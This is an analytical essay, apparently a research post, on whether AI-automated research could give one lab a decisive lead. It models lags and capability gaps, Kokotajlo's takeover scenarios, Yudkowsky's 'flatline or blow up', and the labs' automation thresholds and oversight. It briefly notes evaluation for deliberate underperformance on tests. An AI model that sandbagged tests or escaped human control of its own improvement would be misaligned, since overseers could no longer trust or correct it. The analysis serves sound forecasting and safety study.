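OpenAI paused training for two weeks in mid-2026. Unlike holding back a finished model, which hides progress, pausing training slows it. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, far less than the margin of error. The pause would have slightly narrowed the measured gap if OpenAI was ahead and slightly widened it if OpenAI was behind, but the summer scores were too close to show whether it was ahead.

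On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay will set Anthropic back relative to other labs, whether or not it is currently ahead. Six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points at the public trend, or about twice that if Anthropic is now improving its models at double the old pace. The loss could be smaller because the company is continuing its smaller-scale research. The delay came too late to explain the tie in mid-November.

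Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause doesn't affect its internal progress, but it keeps its public score from rising. If OpenAI keeps releasing models at the usual pace, it will appear to gain more than a point a month on Anthropic, even if the gap between their internal models stays the same.

Anthropic's third measure directly limits AI research automation. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more able. Its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model arrived every three months, they would be without the best available model for about 15% of the year. Each wait slows research only a little, but the effect recurs with every model and grows with the improvement each one brings.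 The measure therefore slows Anthropic most when its AI is speeding up research the most, and it narrows any lead the company has over rivals.

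## What closeness can test if the trigger is partly met

A company can keep the same head start in months while its advantage in capability grows enormously. Suppose two companies follow the same growth law, meaning that they improve at the same speed whenever they are at the same level, and one of them started three months earlier. Let *C*(*t*) be the leader's score at time *t* and *L* the lag. The follower has the score that the leader had *L* ago, so

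gap = *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *L*)

The gap between the leader and the follower is whatever the leader gained during the lag. The lag stays at three months however fast progress is, because the follower passes through the same levels at the same speeds three months later.

The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a follower three months behind trails by 3.5 points. If the follower stayed three months behind, the gap would be 7 points at twice that pace and 35 points at ten times that pace. A gap of 35 points is about the distance between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 of June 2026.

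When the leader speeds up, the gap takes one lag to reach its new size. If the leader's pace doubles today, the gap grows from 3.5 to 7 points over the next three months, until the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up. The gap then stops growing unless the leader's pace rises again.

A steady lag in months is therefore no evidence against the forecast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improvement, lists a widening capability gap over a rival "a few months behind" among the dangers. This danger does not require the rival to fall further behind in time. A critic who cites the closeness of Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence against the forecast has to show that the capability gap between them did not grow.

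That is harder to show because the gap, unlike the lag, depends on the scale used to measure performance. The same paper gives chess as an example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If one program stays a year behind another, the gap between them is constant in Elo, but the difference between their odds of beating that opponent keeps growing. Nobody has established which kind of scale the Epoch index resembles.

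### When a lead of months could be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that holds that whoever first automates AI research can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one, because the pace of research would then depend only on the best AI systems available. This explains why the gap in ability would widen, but not why the lag in time would, since the follower's systems would reach the same ability a few months later and then progress at the same pace. The argument needs a further reason why a fixed lag matters more when progress is fast.

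*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got thirty years ahead of its rivals. But if AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, an equivalent lead would take only 3 to 0.3 years to build up, and leads of that length are fairly common between technology projects. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more, even if progress was continuous and many projects took part.

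By the same proportion, doubling the pace of technology would still require a fifteen-year lead. Anyone who accepts this argument should not expect a decisive lead at today's multipliers, so the lack of one doesn't count against their view.

The proportion is a conjecture. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that an advantage in software has to become an advantage in something else before it threatens anyone, and that factories and weapons programmes might not speed up as much as research. If they don't, a four-month lead in AI might amount to a lead of decades in software design but a very small one in ships.

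Kokotajlo also argued in 2019 that the leading project's advantage would tend to grow. Each project would build on public discoveries and its own secret ones, so the one with the most secrets would make the most new discoveries and extend its lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew this part of the argument, calling it "my big mistake". He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of their acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows on both equally, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks dramatically.

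### How shared progress hides a speed-up

The wind stands for progress that reaches everyone, such as published methods or a coding agent that any company can buy. Its effect is easy to calculate for a single speed-up. Let progress become *m* times as fast for the leader, and let *w* be the share of the speed-up that reaches the follower on the same day. The follower gets the rest only on reaching the level at which the leader sped up. Then

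new lag = *L* / (1 + *w*(*m* − 1))

and the new gap is what the leader gains in that time. The table starts from a lag of three months and a gap of 3.5 points.

| Share of the speed-up that reaches both at once | Lag at twice the pace | Gap at twice the pace | Lag at ten times the pace | Gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 7 points | 3 months | 35 points |
| Half | 2 months | 4.7 points | 17 days | 6.4 points |
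| 90% | 7 weeks | 3.7 points | 10 days | 3.8 points |
| All | 6 weeks | 3.5 points | 9 days | 3.5 points |

Sharing half of the speed-up removes most of the extra gap. Even a tenfold acceleration then leaves the follower 6.4 points behind instead of 35. So a small gap may mean that AI has not sped up research much, or that it has sped up research for everyone.

The record since 2024 looks like the bottom rows, because the gap between the top two companies has barely changed while the lag has more than halved. But most of the speed-up in that period came from reasoning models, which people developed and rivals soon copied. The record is good evidence of how fast that method spread, but improvements that agents make inside a company might spread more slowly, or faster if the rival's agents are finding the same ones.

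Kokotajlo concluded that a strong automatic force works against a decisive lead to the extent that many projects contribute to progress. He still thought that one company would probably get such a lead if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He did not say how he derived that figure.

### What would lengthen the lag

The lag grows only if the two companies follow different growth laws, and the most obvious cause of a difference is chips. If a larger supply lets the leader progress 20% faster than its rival would at the same level, the rival needs 14.4 months to cover what the leader covered in 12, so the lag grows by 2.4 months for every year of the leader's progress. This could happen even if AI did no research, so a lengthening lag would support the forecast only after allowing for differences in chips, staff and money.

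Secrecy could lengthen the lag too, by depriving the follower of progress it now gets without doing the work itself. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo expected research to speed up far more than leaks and spying, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that would change little. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Spies and entrepreneurs did smuggle the blueprints for Britain's early industrial technology out of the country, but Britain had a whole economy to guard for decades, and an AI company might need to guard one research programme for a year or two.

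But a company that keeps its discoveries out of its products gives up revenue, and rivals that sell theirs may outspend it. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies can operate for years on investors' money, and he imagined the leaders "going quiet" early in the acceleration. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have kept many of their methods secret but continued to sell agents to any paying customer.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement* and the posts that followed it in December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvements would "definitely stay put, not spread" as long as projects had "completely incommensurable architectures". That premise no longer holds for the leading companies, whose language models share the Transformer design. A training trick that works at one company may well work at another, so it will stay with the company that found it only if people keep it secret.

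Better private research tools are the cause closest to the forecast, but they lengthen the lag only if the follower would still lack them once its models reached the leader's current level. If the leader's agents are better only because its models are better, the follower will have equally good agents when it reaches that level, so the growth law is the same for both and the lag does not change. The lag would grow if the leader had, for example, a system for choosing experiments, built on years of its own records, that made its research faster than that of a rival whose models scored the same. Outsiders cannot see such a tool in the index, though they might infer it if one company kept gaining time on another with similar chips and models.

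Kokotajlo's list of forces that might lengthen a lead also includes talent and investment, which flow towards the company people believe is ahead, and the data that company gets from having more users. Successful businesses ordinarily have these advantages, and the two leading AI companies have had them for years without either getting far ahead of the other.

### What today's scores can detect

A progress multiplier of 1.3, near the low end of the estimates for 2026, would widen the gap from 3.5 points to about 4.6, assuming a three-month lag and no sharing. That increase of about one point is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The 90% interval for a leading model's score extends about three points each way, and the interval for the gap between two models with independent errors of this size extends about four.

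The next table shows how little a measured gap of 3.5 points would then establish. It starts with a 50% chance for each of two hypotheses, that the true gap is still 3.5 points and that it has grown to the predicted size. It assumes normally distributed errors and a known lag of three months.

| Multiplier | Predicted gap | Chance that the gap has grown as predicted, after measuring 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
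| 1.3 | 4.6 points | 48% |
| 1.7 | 6.0 points | 38% |
| 2 | 7.0 points | 27% |
| 10 | 35 points | Practically zero |

The measurement is almost worthless at a multiplier of 1.3 and would be decisive at 10. Lifland and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 1.7, at which one comparison is weak evidence but several good ones together might be meaningful.

In some ways the table is too pessimistic. Models tested on the same benchmarks share part of their error, and that part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Averaging over many models would reduce the rest. By the usual rule of thumb, about 23 independent comparisons would be enough to detect a one-point change.

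But averaging does not help with the other unknown, the lag, which nobody observes separately from the scores. If the follower had improved its organisation and cut its lag from 3 months to 2.3, a multiplier of 1.3 would leave the gap unchanged at about 3.5 points. Release dates alone have moved the public gap by several points, and the companies' unreleased models may be further apart than their products. An analyst looking for a one-point effect would need a good estimate of what the lag would have been without AI, and no such estimate exists.

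### Updating when the trigger is uncertain

A forecaster might not be sure that the trigger has occurred at all. Suppose "close" means that no company is more than ten points ahead on the index. Someone judges that the companies would stay close with probability 0.2 if the forecast is right and the trigger has been met, and with probability 0.9 otherwise. They begin with 50% confidence in the forecast, and their confidence in the trigger does not depend on it. If *q* is the probability that the trigger has been met, a correct forecast gives closeness a probability of

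0.2*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)

and a mistaken one gives it 0.9. Bayes' rule divides the first number by the sum of the two, because both hypotheses began with equal odds.

| Probability that the trigger has been met | Probability of closeness if the forecast is right | Confidence in the forecast after seeing closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 38% |
| 25% | 0.725 | 45% |
| 0% | 0.90 | 50% |

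If the trigger has certainly been met, closeness counts heavily against the forecast. If there is a 25% chance that it has been met, closeness lowers confidence in the forecast by only five percentage points, and if it has certainly not been met, closeness changes nothing. Two people who agree on what the forecast means and on every benchmark score can therefore reach quite different conclusions because they disagree about what agents do inside the companies.

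Closeness also changes the probability of the trigger. In the 25% case, someone certain that the forecast is right should lower that probability to 7% after seeing that no company has pulled away, while someone certain that it is wrong should leave it at 25%. Both would be reasoning correctly from their beliefs, which is one way the two camps at the CSET workshop could each accommodate the same evidence. It would be a mistake to put the lowered probability back into the calculation and conclude that closeness hardly counts, because that uses the same observation twice.

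If the trigger is 25% met, rather than 25% likely to have been met, there is no uncertainty about the trigger, only a weaker effect to look for. On the graded reading, if the forecast is right, partial automation might lower the probability of closeness from 0.9 to 0.85. Seeing closeness would then reduce confidence in the forecast from 50% to 49%. On the threshold reading, the probability stays at 0.9, so seeing closeness doesn't change that confidence.

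The figure of 0.2 is the most doubtful part of the example. It fits a forecast that one company will pull far ahead within months of the trigger. A forecaster who expects a constant three-month lag and a pace only twice as fast predicts a gap of 7 points, which still counts as close under the ten-point definition. That forecaster gives closeness a high probability whether or not the trigger has occurred, so observing it is only weak evidence about the trigger. A forecaster therefore has to derive the figure from a stated pace, lag and degree of sharing.

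Repeating the calculation every month would also be wrong, because the companies' positions in one month largely determine their positions in the next. Three months of data therefore contain little more information than one. If the trigger were certain, someone who treated three months of closeness as three independent tests would lower their confidence from 50% to about 1%.

### If every company automated at once

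Defenders of the forecast can object that these comparisons lack a control group, because Anthropic and OpenAI both began using strong coding agents within a short period. The two companies could remain close even if the agents sped up research at both. On this view, the forecast concerns a project that improves itself while others do not, and that situation has not arisen.

The objection succeeds against one inference, because equal progress at two equally automated companies doesn't show how much automation speeds up research. Measuring the speedup requires comparing their pace with an earlier pace or with a less automated company's.

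The forecast can still be tested, because it was about competitors. The early forecasters did not assume that everyone else would stand still. In Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, an imagined opponent objects that the rest of the world would be having an intelligence explosion too, and Kokotajlo replies that the leader would still pull ahead by keeping its discoveries to itself. Testing the forecast therefore requires a case where one competitor automated its research before the others, even if only shortly before.

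Suppose two companies are tied and each gains 14 points a year, until automation doubles one company's pace six months before the other's. The first company gains 14 points in that half-year while its rival gains 7. Once the rival's pace also doubles, the gap stays at 7 points, which is three months of progress at the new pace. If both companies had automated on the same day from the same level, there would be no gap at any multiplier, so their closeness could not be used to test for a speedup.

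So the objection depends on dates that are poorly known. Anthropic has published the share of its research that Claude leads, but OpenAI uses other measures, and neither set of figures shows which company reached a given level of automation first. If they reached it a few weeks apart, the expected gap is too small to see.

The reason the companies automated at about the same time also matters. If each developed its agents independently, the timing was partly luck. If one copied the other or bought similar tools, progress spread between projects, which counts against any forecast that predicted improvements would stay within one project. A defender of such a forecast can't excuse it by saying that everyone got the improvements at once.

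Companies further behind offer more contrast. The best Chinese model was further behind the leader in 2026 than in 2025, as the forecast predicts. But the Chinese companies may also differ in chips, money and release schedules, and the gap was nearly as large in 2024, before agents did much of the work. A fairer test would compare companies with similar resources that adopted agents at different times, and check whether the gap between them changed after each adoption. That requires the adoption dates, which are missing.

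Progress could even become self-sustaining across the field without doing so at any one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the balance with a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic, and treats the network through which gains spread as a separate influence. If each company's improvements mostly helped the others, the field might reach self-sustaining progress even though no company could do so alone. The trigger would then have occurred in some sense, but there would be no reason to expect any one company to win.

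### Whether steady progress refutes "flatline or blow up"

Yudkowsky's 2008 posts contain another prediction, which a single company could test even without rivals. He wrote that when a process that makes improvements turns on itself, "it should either flatline or blow up." Evolution, he argued, had applied roughly constant pressure and produced brains at a steady or rising rate. Roughly constant human brains had then produced technology at an exponential rate or faster. An AI that improved its own thinking would turn this chain into a loop, because the technology produced would improve the intelligence producing it. Yudkowsky thought such a loop would either run out of improvements quickly, as Eurisko did, or accelerate beyond anything people could follow. It would progress at a human pace only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a condition he called an "extremely narrow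 soft-takeoff keyhole".

AI progress since 2024 has been fast, but it has neither stalled nor exploded. Whether that counts against the claim depends mainly on how far the loop is closed. Yudkowsky didn't predict either outcome for the early phase, in which programmers drive the AI's improvement. Today's companies also keep adding staff and chips. In the simple model of software progress, where *r* × *f* measures the strength of the feedback, a value of 0.5 doubles the steady pace as long as those outside inputs keep growing. If they stop growing while *r* × *f* is still 0.5 and *r* is 1, each doubling of software takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Progress in a partly closed loop can therefore look steady because companies keep adding staff and chips.

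This is why Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration with outside inputs held fixed. Under this definition, technology has to grow faster when its level is higher, without extra researchers. No AI company has held its inputs fixed long enough to run this test, so present progress is weak evidence for or against Yudkowsky's claim.

The claim would still be doubtful for a fully closed loop, because the keyhole may be wider than he thought. Suppose two loops have fixed inputs, an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes six months. In one, *f* is 0.75, so *r* × *f* is 0.9 and progress will gradually slow. In the other, *f* is 0.9, so the product is 1.08 and progress will accelerate without limit. After five doublings, or between two and three years, the next doubling takes 8 months in the slowing loop and 4.8 months in the accelerating one. If the benchmarks are noisy,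 an observer could reasonably call both loops steady.

Yudkowsky's own comparison was with a nuclear pile, where each neutron releases slightly more or less than one further neutron. A small excess over that threshold is explosive only when each generation is short. At 1.0006, doubling takes more than a thousand generations of neutrons, but these are so short that the reaction can double in a tenth of a second. If a generation took three months, as a new AI model might, doubling with the same growth per generation would take almost 290 years.

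*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* bases its argument on this quantity, the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the loop. It shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. That seems unlikely, because training runs and experiments take time. If generations reach some minimum length and each improves the AI by the same proportion, growth is a steady exponential at machine speed. The paper sketches a sequence in which progress starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates to this faster exponential, and finally levels off.

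Such steady growth could still be too fast to manage. If each generation took a month and doubled the AI's ability, the AI would be about 4,000 times as able after a year, yet its progress would be a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Yudkowsky would then have been right about the danger, even though he was wrong about the shape of the curve. He did write that progress might look exponential over any short enough period, but he did not expect it to be just a faster version of the old growth.

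That allowance and a second one make the claim hard to refute. He also counted an AI as having flatlined if its current plans for improvement would take it fifty years, even if it was still improving and would explode eventually. Slow progress therefore counts as a stall, while fast steady progress counts as a short stretch of an explosion. Only moderate progress over a long time would refute the claim, and he did not say how moderate or how long.

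Past measurements alone cannot show whether growth will reach infinity. The same paper on intelligence explosions proves that this depends on the whole future relationship between an AI's ability and its rate of improvement. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity at any date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that self-improvement may later stall if people and machines cannot produce good enough evaluations fast enough, and that physical work such as making chips would slow it. The paper proposes looking for scaling laws of recursive improvement, which would predict from early data when and at what level a trend would plateau.

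If AI did the research and progress ran at two or three times the human pace for several years, with staff and chips held fixed, that would be strong evidence against "flatline or blow up". It would also be evidence that the keyhole isn't narrow, even if one company had a large lead throughout. A tie between two companies wouldn't be enough by itself, because both could be exploding.

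## What level of automation would count

Anyone who holds that the trigger has not occurred should be able to say what would show that it had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a level of research automation at which they would treat a model as a serious new risk. They wrote these thresholds to decide when to strengthen their safeguards, not to score forecasts, but they are public and dated, and none depends on how the companies rank.

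### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs would be enough for Critical:

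- an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist
- a model generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks for the same step in 2024.

Each of these signs can appear without the others, and without full automation. Researchers who direct very good agents might progress five times as fast while still making every important decision. A superhuman agent might not speed up research at all if its experiments had to wait for chips.

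OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, grouped self-improvement with a model's ability to act alone for long periods and to copy itself, under "Model Autonomy". OpenAI separated self-improvement from those abilities in 2025 because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration is a different danger and needs different tests. The wording may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building.

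OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, but that rating is for cybersecurity, and the seven safety points that open the card do not mention self-improvement. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it wrote that its first framework came well before models "approached" their present level of self-improvement capabilities. That suggests progress towards a threshold, not that a model has crossed one. OpenAI's other statements fit High better than Critical, since it says it has an automated research intern and does not aim to have an automated researcher until 2028.

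Anthropic has revised its threshold more often. In October 2024 it added one for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the threshold referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July.

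Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines a doubling in pace by the resulting progress, not by how much researchers get done. If training compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the pace would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to 81-fold.

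The comparison is also stricter than before. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would have expected, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. This fixes a weakness in the 2018–2024 baseline, under which the speed-up from reasoning models in 2024 could have counted as a near-doubling even though it had little to do with automation.

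Anthropic's own central estimate of the speed-up from AI in August was just below 2 times.

*Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets the threshold at fully automating a Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. Version 3.0, from 2025, also recommended high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Replacing one team is a lower bar than replacing a company's whole research staff, but Google's cost limit is tighter than Anthropic's. An AI that spent $4 million doing the job of a researcher who costs $1 million would meet Anthropic's limit but not Google's. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in early 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code, but that figure does not show whether any team could work without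 people.

### Milestones, levels and configurations

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, attaches a speed to each stage of automation.

| Milestone in *AI 2027* | What the AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, much faster and more cheaply than the best engineer | 5 times |
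| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, on the same terms | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human researcher | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every kind of intellectual work, far better than the best people | 2,000 times |

These figures cover only improvements in algorithms. If algorithms and compute have equal weight, as in Cotra's model, a superhuman coder that makes algorithmic progress five times as fast makes overall progress three times as fast. By the same conversion, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled implies that its algorithmic progress has tripled, if compute was not part of the cause. In the scenario, the leading company's algorithmic progress triples in January 2027, before it has a superhuman coder.

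The later AI Futures model, from the same group, begins instead with an "automated coder", which could replace a project's entire coding staff. It calculates how fast research would go at each point rather than assigning a fixed speed to each milestone. This is an improvement because an AI's ability to do a job doesn't by itself determine how much it speeds up progress, which also depends on chips.

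In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Its five levels describe how much control over improvement passes to the AI:

1. The AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. It finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. It decides what the model learns next.
4. It decides how to adapt after release.
5. It can redesign the process of improvement itself.

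The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. They placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Level 5 therefore can't be the trigger by itself, because small research projects would already have met it. *The Last AI Built by Humans* leaves sustained gains over successive generations as an open problem. A system's level also reveals little about its scale or speed. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places its system for teaching robots reusable skills at the first three levels, though the system improves a store of skills and has no part in building frontier models. Eurisko would also rank high, because it could change its rules for changing rules.

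Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases, so requiring a person's approval does not by itself rule out the trigger.

Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because the same model can be used for either. A model that fixes bugs while an engineer checks each change is doing routine work. It would be much closer to the trigger if it chose the experiments, trained a successor and handed the next round of work to that successor.

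*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts AI-assisted research as recursive self-improvement only if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. Neither more AI involvement nor a better component guarantees this. Under this test, Claude's hundreds of fixes to Anthropic's API would be routine development, but a better method of choosing experiments would go beyond that if Claude used it to find a still better method. The paper adds that anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement must specify how much people are involved and at which points.

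### The same facts under each criterion

The table applies each criterion to the same facts about late 2026. Agents write most of the code at Anthropic and lead about a quarter of its research, but people still choose the goals. METR estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled.

| Criterion | What it measures | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Ability, judged by its effect on researchers | Probably met |
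| OpenAI's Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Ability | Not met |
| OpenAI's Critical: five times the 2024 pace | Speed | Not met |
| Anthropic: replace all researchers | Removal of people | Not met |
| Anthropic: double the pace | Speed | Borderline |
| Google DeepMind: replace one research team | Removal of people | Probably not met |
| *AI 2027*: superhuman coder | Ability | Not met |
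| AI Futures model: automated coder | Removal of people from coding | Not met |
| Chinese roadmap: Levels 1 and 2 | Control over improvement | Met |
| Chinese roadmap: Level 5 | Control over improvement | Met in some research papers, but not at the leading companies |
| Bostrom's crossover | Share of the improvement | Close, and hard to calculate |

OpenAI's High level is probably met because the company's agents complete some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The agents often need someone to intervene, but a human assistant would too. The coding milestones are not met, since people still have to review the agents' code.

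The superhuman research scientist is the vaguest item on the list. TasteVal found that one model beats experts at designing and interpreting small experiments, while people remain better at choosing goals. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman scientist from the narrow superhuman performance that already exists. Without one, OpenAI could use the same test results to announce the milestone early or deny it for years.

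The two speed criteria disagree mainly because they set different thresholds. The best public score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's criterion would require something like 70 points a year for several months. No public result comes near that rate. Anthropic's criterion requires only a doubling, and METR's estimate is so uncertain that honest assessors could disagree about whether the true figure is above or below that. METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration would satisfy the condition about causes. It is unclear whether the trend points to still greater acceleration.

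According to Anthropic's policy, the company is close to doubling its pace but far from being able to replace its researchers. The trigger may therefore be happening now if it means a change of pace, but it remains well in the future if it means a loss of human control over research.

### Which criterion fits a decisive lead

A project pulls ahead of its rivals by improving faster than they do. Its AI's abilities, the share of the work the AI does, and whether people are present affect its lead only by changing how fast it improves. Speed is therefore the criterion that best matches the mechanism in the forecasts, provided that it measures only the speed AI adds and that better AI keeps adding more speed.

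A criterion for the forecasts should use the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster progress is with AI than it would be without it, rather than the observed pace of progress. In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be met if AI dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it so much that the overall rate stayed constant or fell. That suits a policy meant to warn of runaway acceleration, but it would miss a company that pulls ahead of its rivals without speeding up. Suppose ideas become so hard to find that a company without AI would progress at a third of its old pace, and AI triples that reduced pace. The company would progress at its old pace, but a rival without the same AI would take a year to cover what the company covers in four months, and so would fall another eight months behind each year.

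No particular multiplier marks the point at which improvement sustains itself. If, as before, compute supplies half of normal progress and keeps growing steadily, software must improve three times as fast to double overall progress and nine times as fast to quintuple it. If feedback alone produced these speeds and they had leveled off, the simple model of software progress would put *r* × *f* at about 0.67 for Anthropic's doubling and 0.89 for OpenAI's fivefold pace, both below the self-sustaining level of 1. Anthropic's clause about the trend therefore matters as much as its doubling. A multiplier that stays at 2 as models improve describes a useful tool, but one that rises from 2 to 3 to 5 while staff and chips grow as before describes the loop that Yudkowsky had in mind.

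A serious drawback of measuring speed is that it gives late warning. If a company took four months to confirm that its research was moving five times as fast, it would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in twenty months. Ability tests can give earlier warning, and outsiders can run them on any public model without a company's help. They are better for deciding when to strengthen safeguards. But they measure what an AI could do under test conditions, and a company may not have enough chips, or trust the AI enough, to use it that way.

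The share of research work led by AI agents is easier to record, because companies can log which tasks an agent led. But it could overstate how much agents contribute to the next model, since some tasks matter more than others and the easy ones may be automated first. Supporters can answer that a rising share still shows agents are doing more of the research, whereas a rise in speed might come from chips or hiring. That is a reason to measure speed as well, and to use the share as evidence of what caused any increase.

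There is a stronger case for waiting until people are no longer needed. *From AGI to ASI* connects an explosive transition particularly with systems that can improve themselves fully autonomously over an extended range of capabilities. Chan and colleagues explain that AI could do nearly all the research while one human activity, such as setting its direction, still limited the pace. Automating that activity might barely change most measures of automation yet speed up progress dramatically. If so, a modest multiplier today is weak evidence of what will happen once the last bottleneck is removed, and the threshold reading is correct.

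But if removing people produced such a jump, a speed criterion would detect it. Detecting it several months late would not matter much for scoring a forecast, though it would for preventing a disaster.

### Fixing the criterion before the outcome

A workable criterion could be that the trigger has occurred at a company when its progress multiplier reaches 2 and a later test with a better model gives a clearly higher figure, after allowing for changes in staff and chips. The threshold of 2 is a convention, but Anthropic chose it before METR's November result, and a doubling is large enough to notice. Someone who prefers 5 can use that instead if they commit to it now.

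Anthropic already plans to wait 14 days before using new models for capabilities research, which provides part of the test. If it then gave each new model to randomly chosen teams on day 14 and to the others on day 42, the difference in their progress over those four weeks would be an estimate of how much one improvement in AI speeds up the next. Four weeks is too short to observe much progress in finished models, so the teams would need an agreed measure of research results. The teams that waited might also save up tasks for the new model. Repeating the trial with several models would help with the short timeframe, but not with the saved-up tasks.

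If the definition is left open, companies can change it as the evidence comes in. Anthropic revised its threshold in July 2026, a month before estimating that it was just short of a doubling. OpenAI began rewriting its framework when one of its models neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. Neither change proves bad faith, and Anthropic sensibly explained that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a scorer needs rules that predate the evidence. The simplest method is to name a version, such as the policy of July 8, and apply it even if the company later replaces it.

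The rules should also state what happens if a company's safety commitments affect its lead. Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic thus treats crossing the threshold and being ahead as separate facts, as the forecast must, since the first is its condition and the second is its prediction. But keeping the promise would reduce the lead that the forecast predicts, and a scorer who ignored the delay would wrongly count the smaller lead against the forecast.

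People may find it easier to agree on a threshold before it is reached than afterwards. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. In response, the think tank IFP proposed setting thresholds above which companies would move resources into safety work or wider use of existing AI. It suggests that thresholds could help opposing camps compromise, because they disagree partly about what level of automation and speed-up is possible. A sceptic who thinks a fivefold speed-up will never happen gives up little by agreeing to act if it does. The same reasoning applies to scoring predictions, because people with different expectations can still settle in advance what would prove them wrong.

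Outside checks are weak. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, the system card for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance on tests, but none for self-improvement. Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model past the automation threshold, and the reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic decides whether the model is past the threshold. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review, which partly closes this gap. Anthropic's risk reports must also cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so outsiders should eventually learn if the company removes people from much of the work.

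### What the metrics would have to show

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics of AI research automation and its effects. No single metric would settle the matter, but together they could show whether AI caused a rise in speed. The table gives the ten that bear most directly on the trigger. The middle column lists the results that the proposed criterion would require. Chan and colleagues did not set these thresholds.

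| Metric | What it would have to show | What else could produce that result |
|---|---|---|
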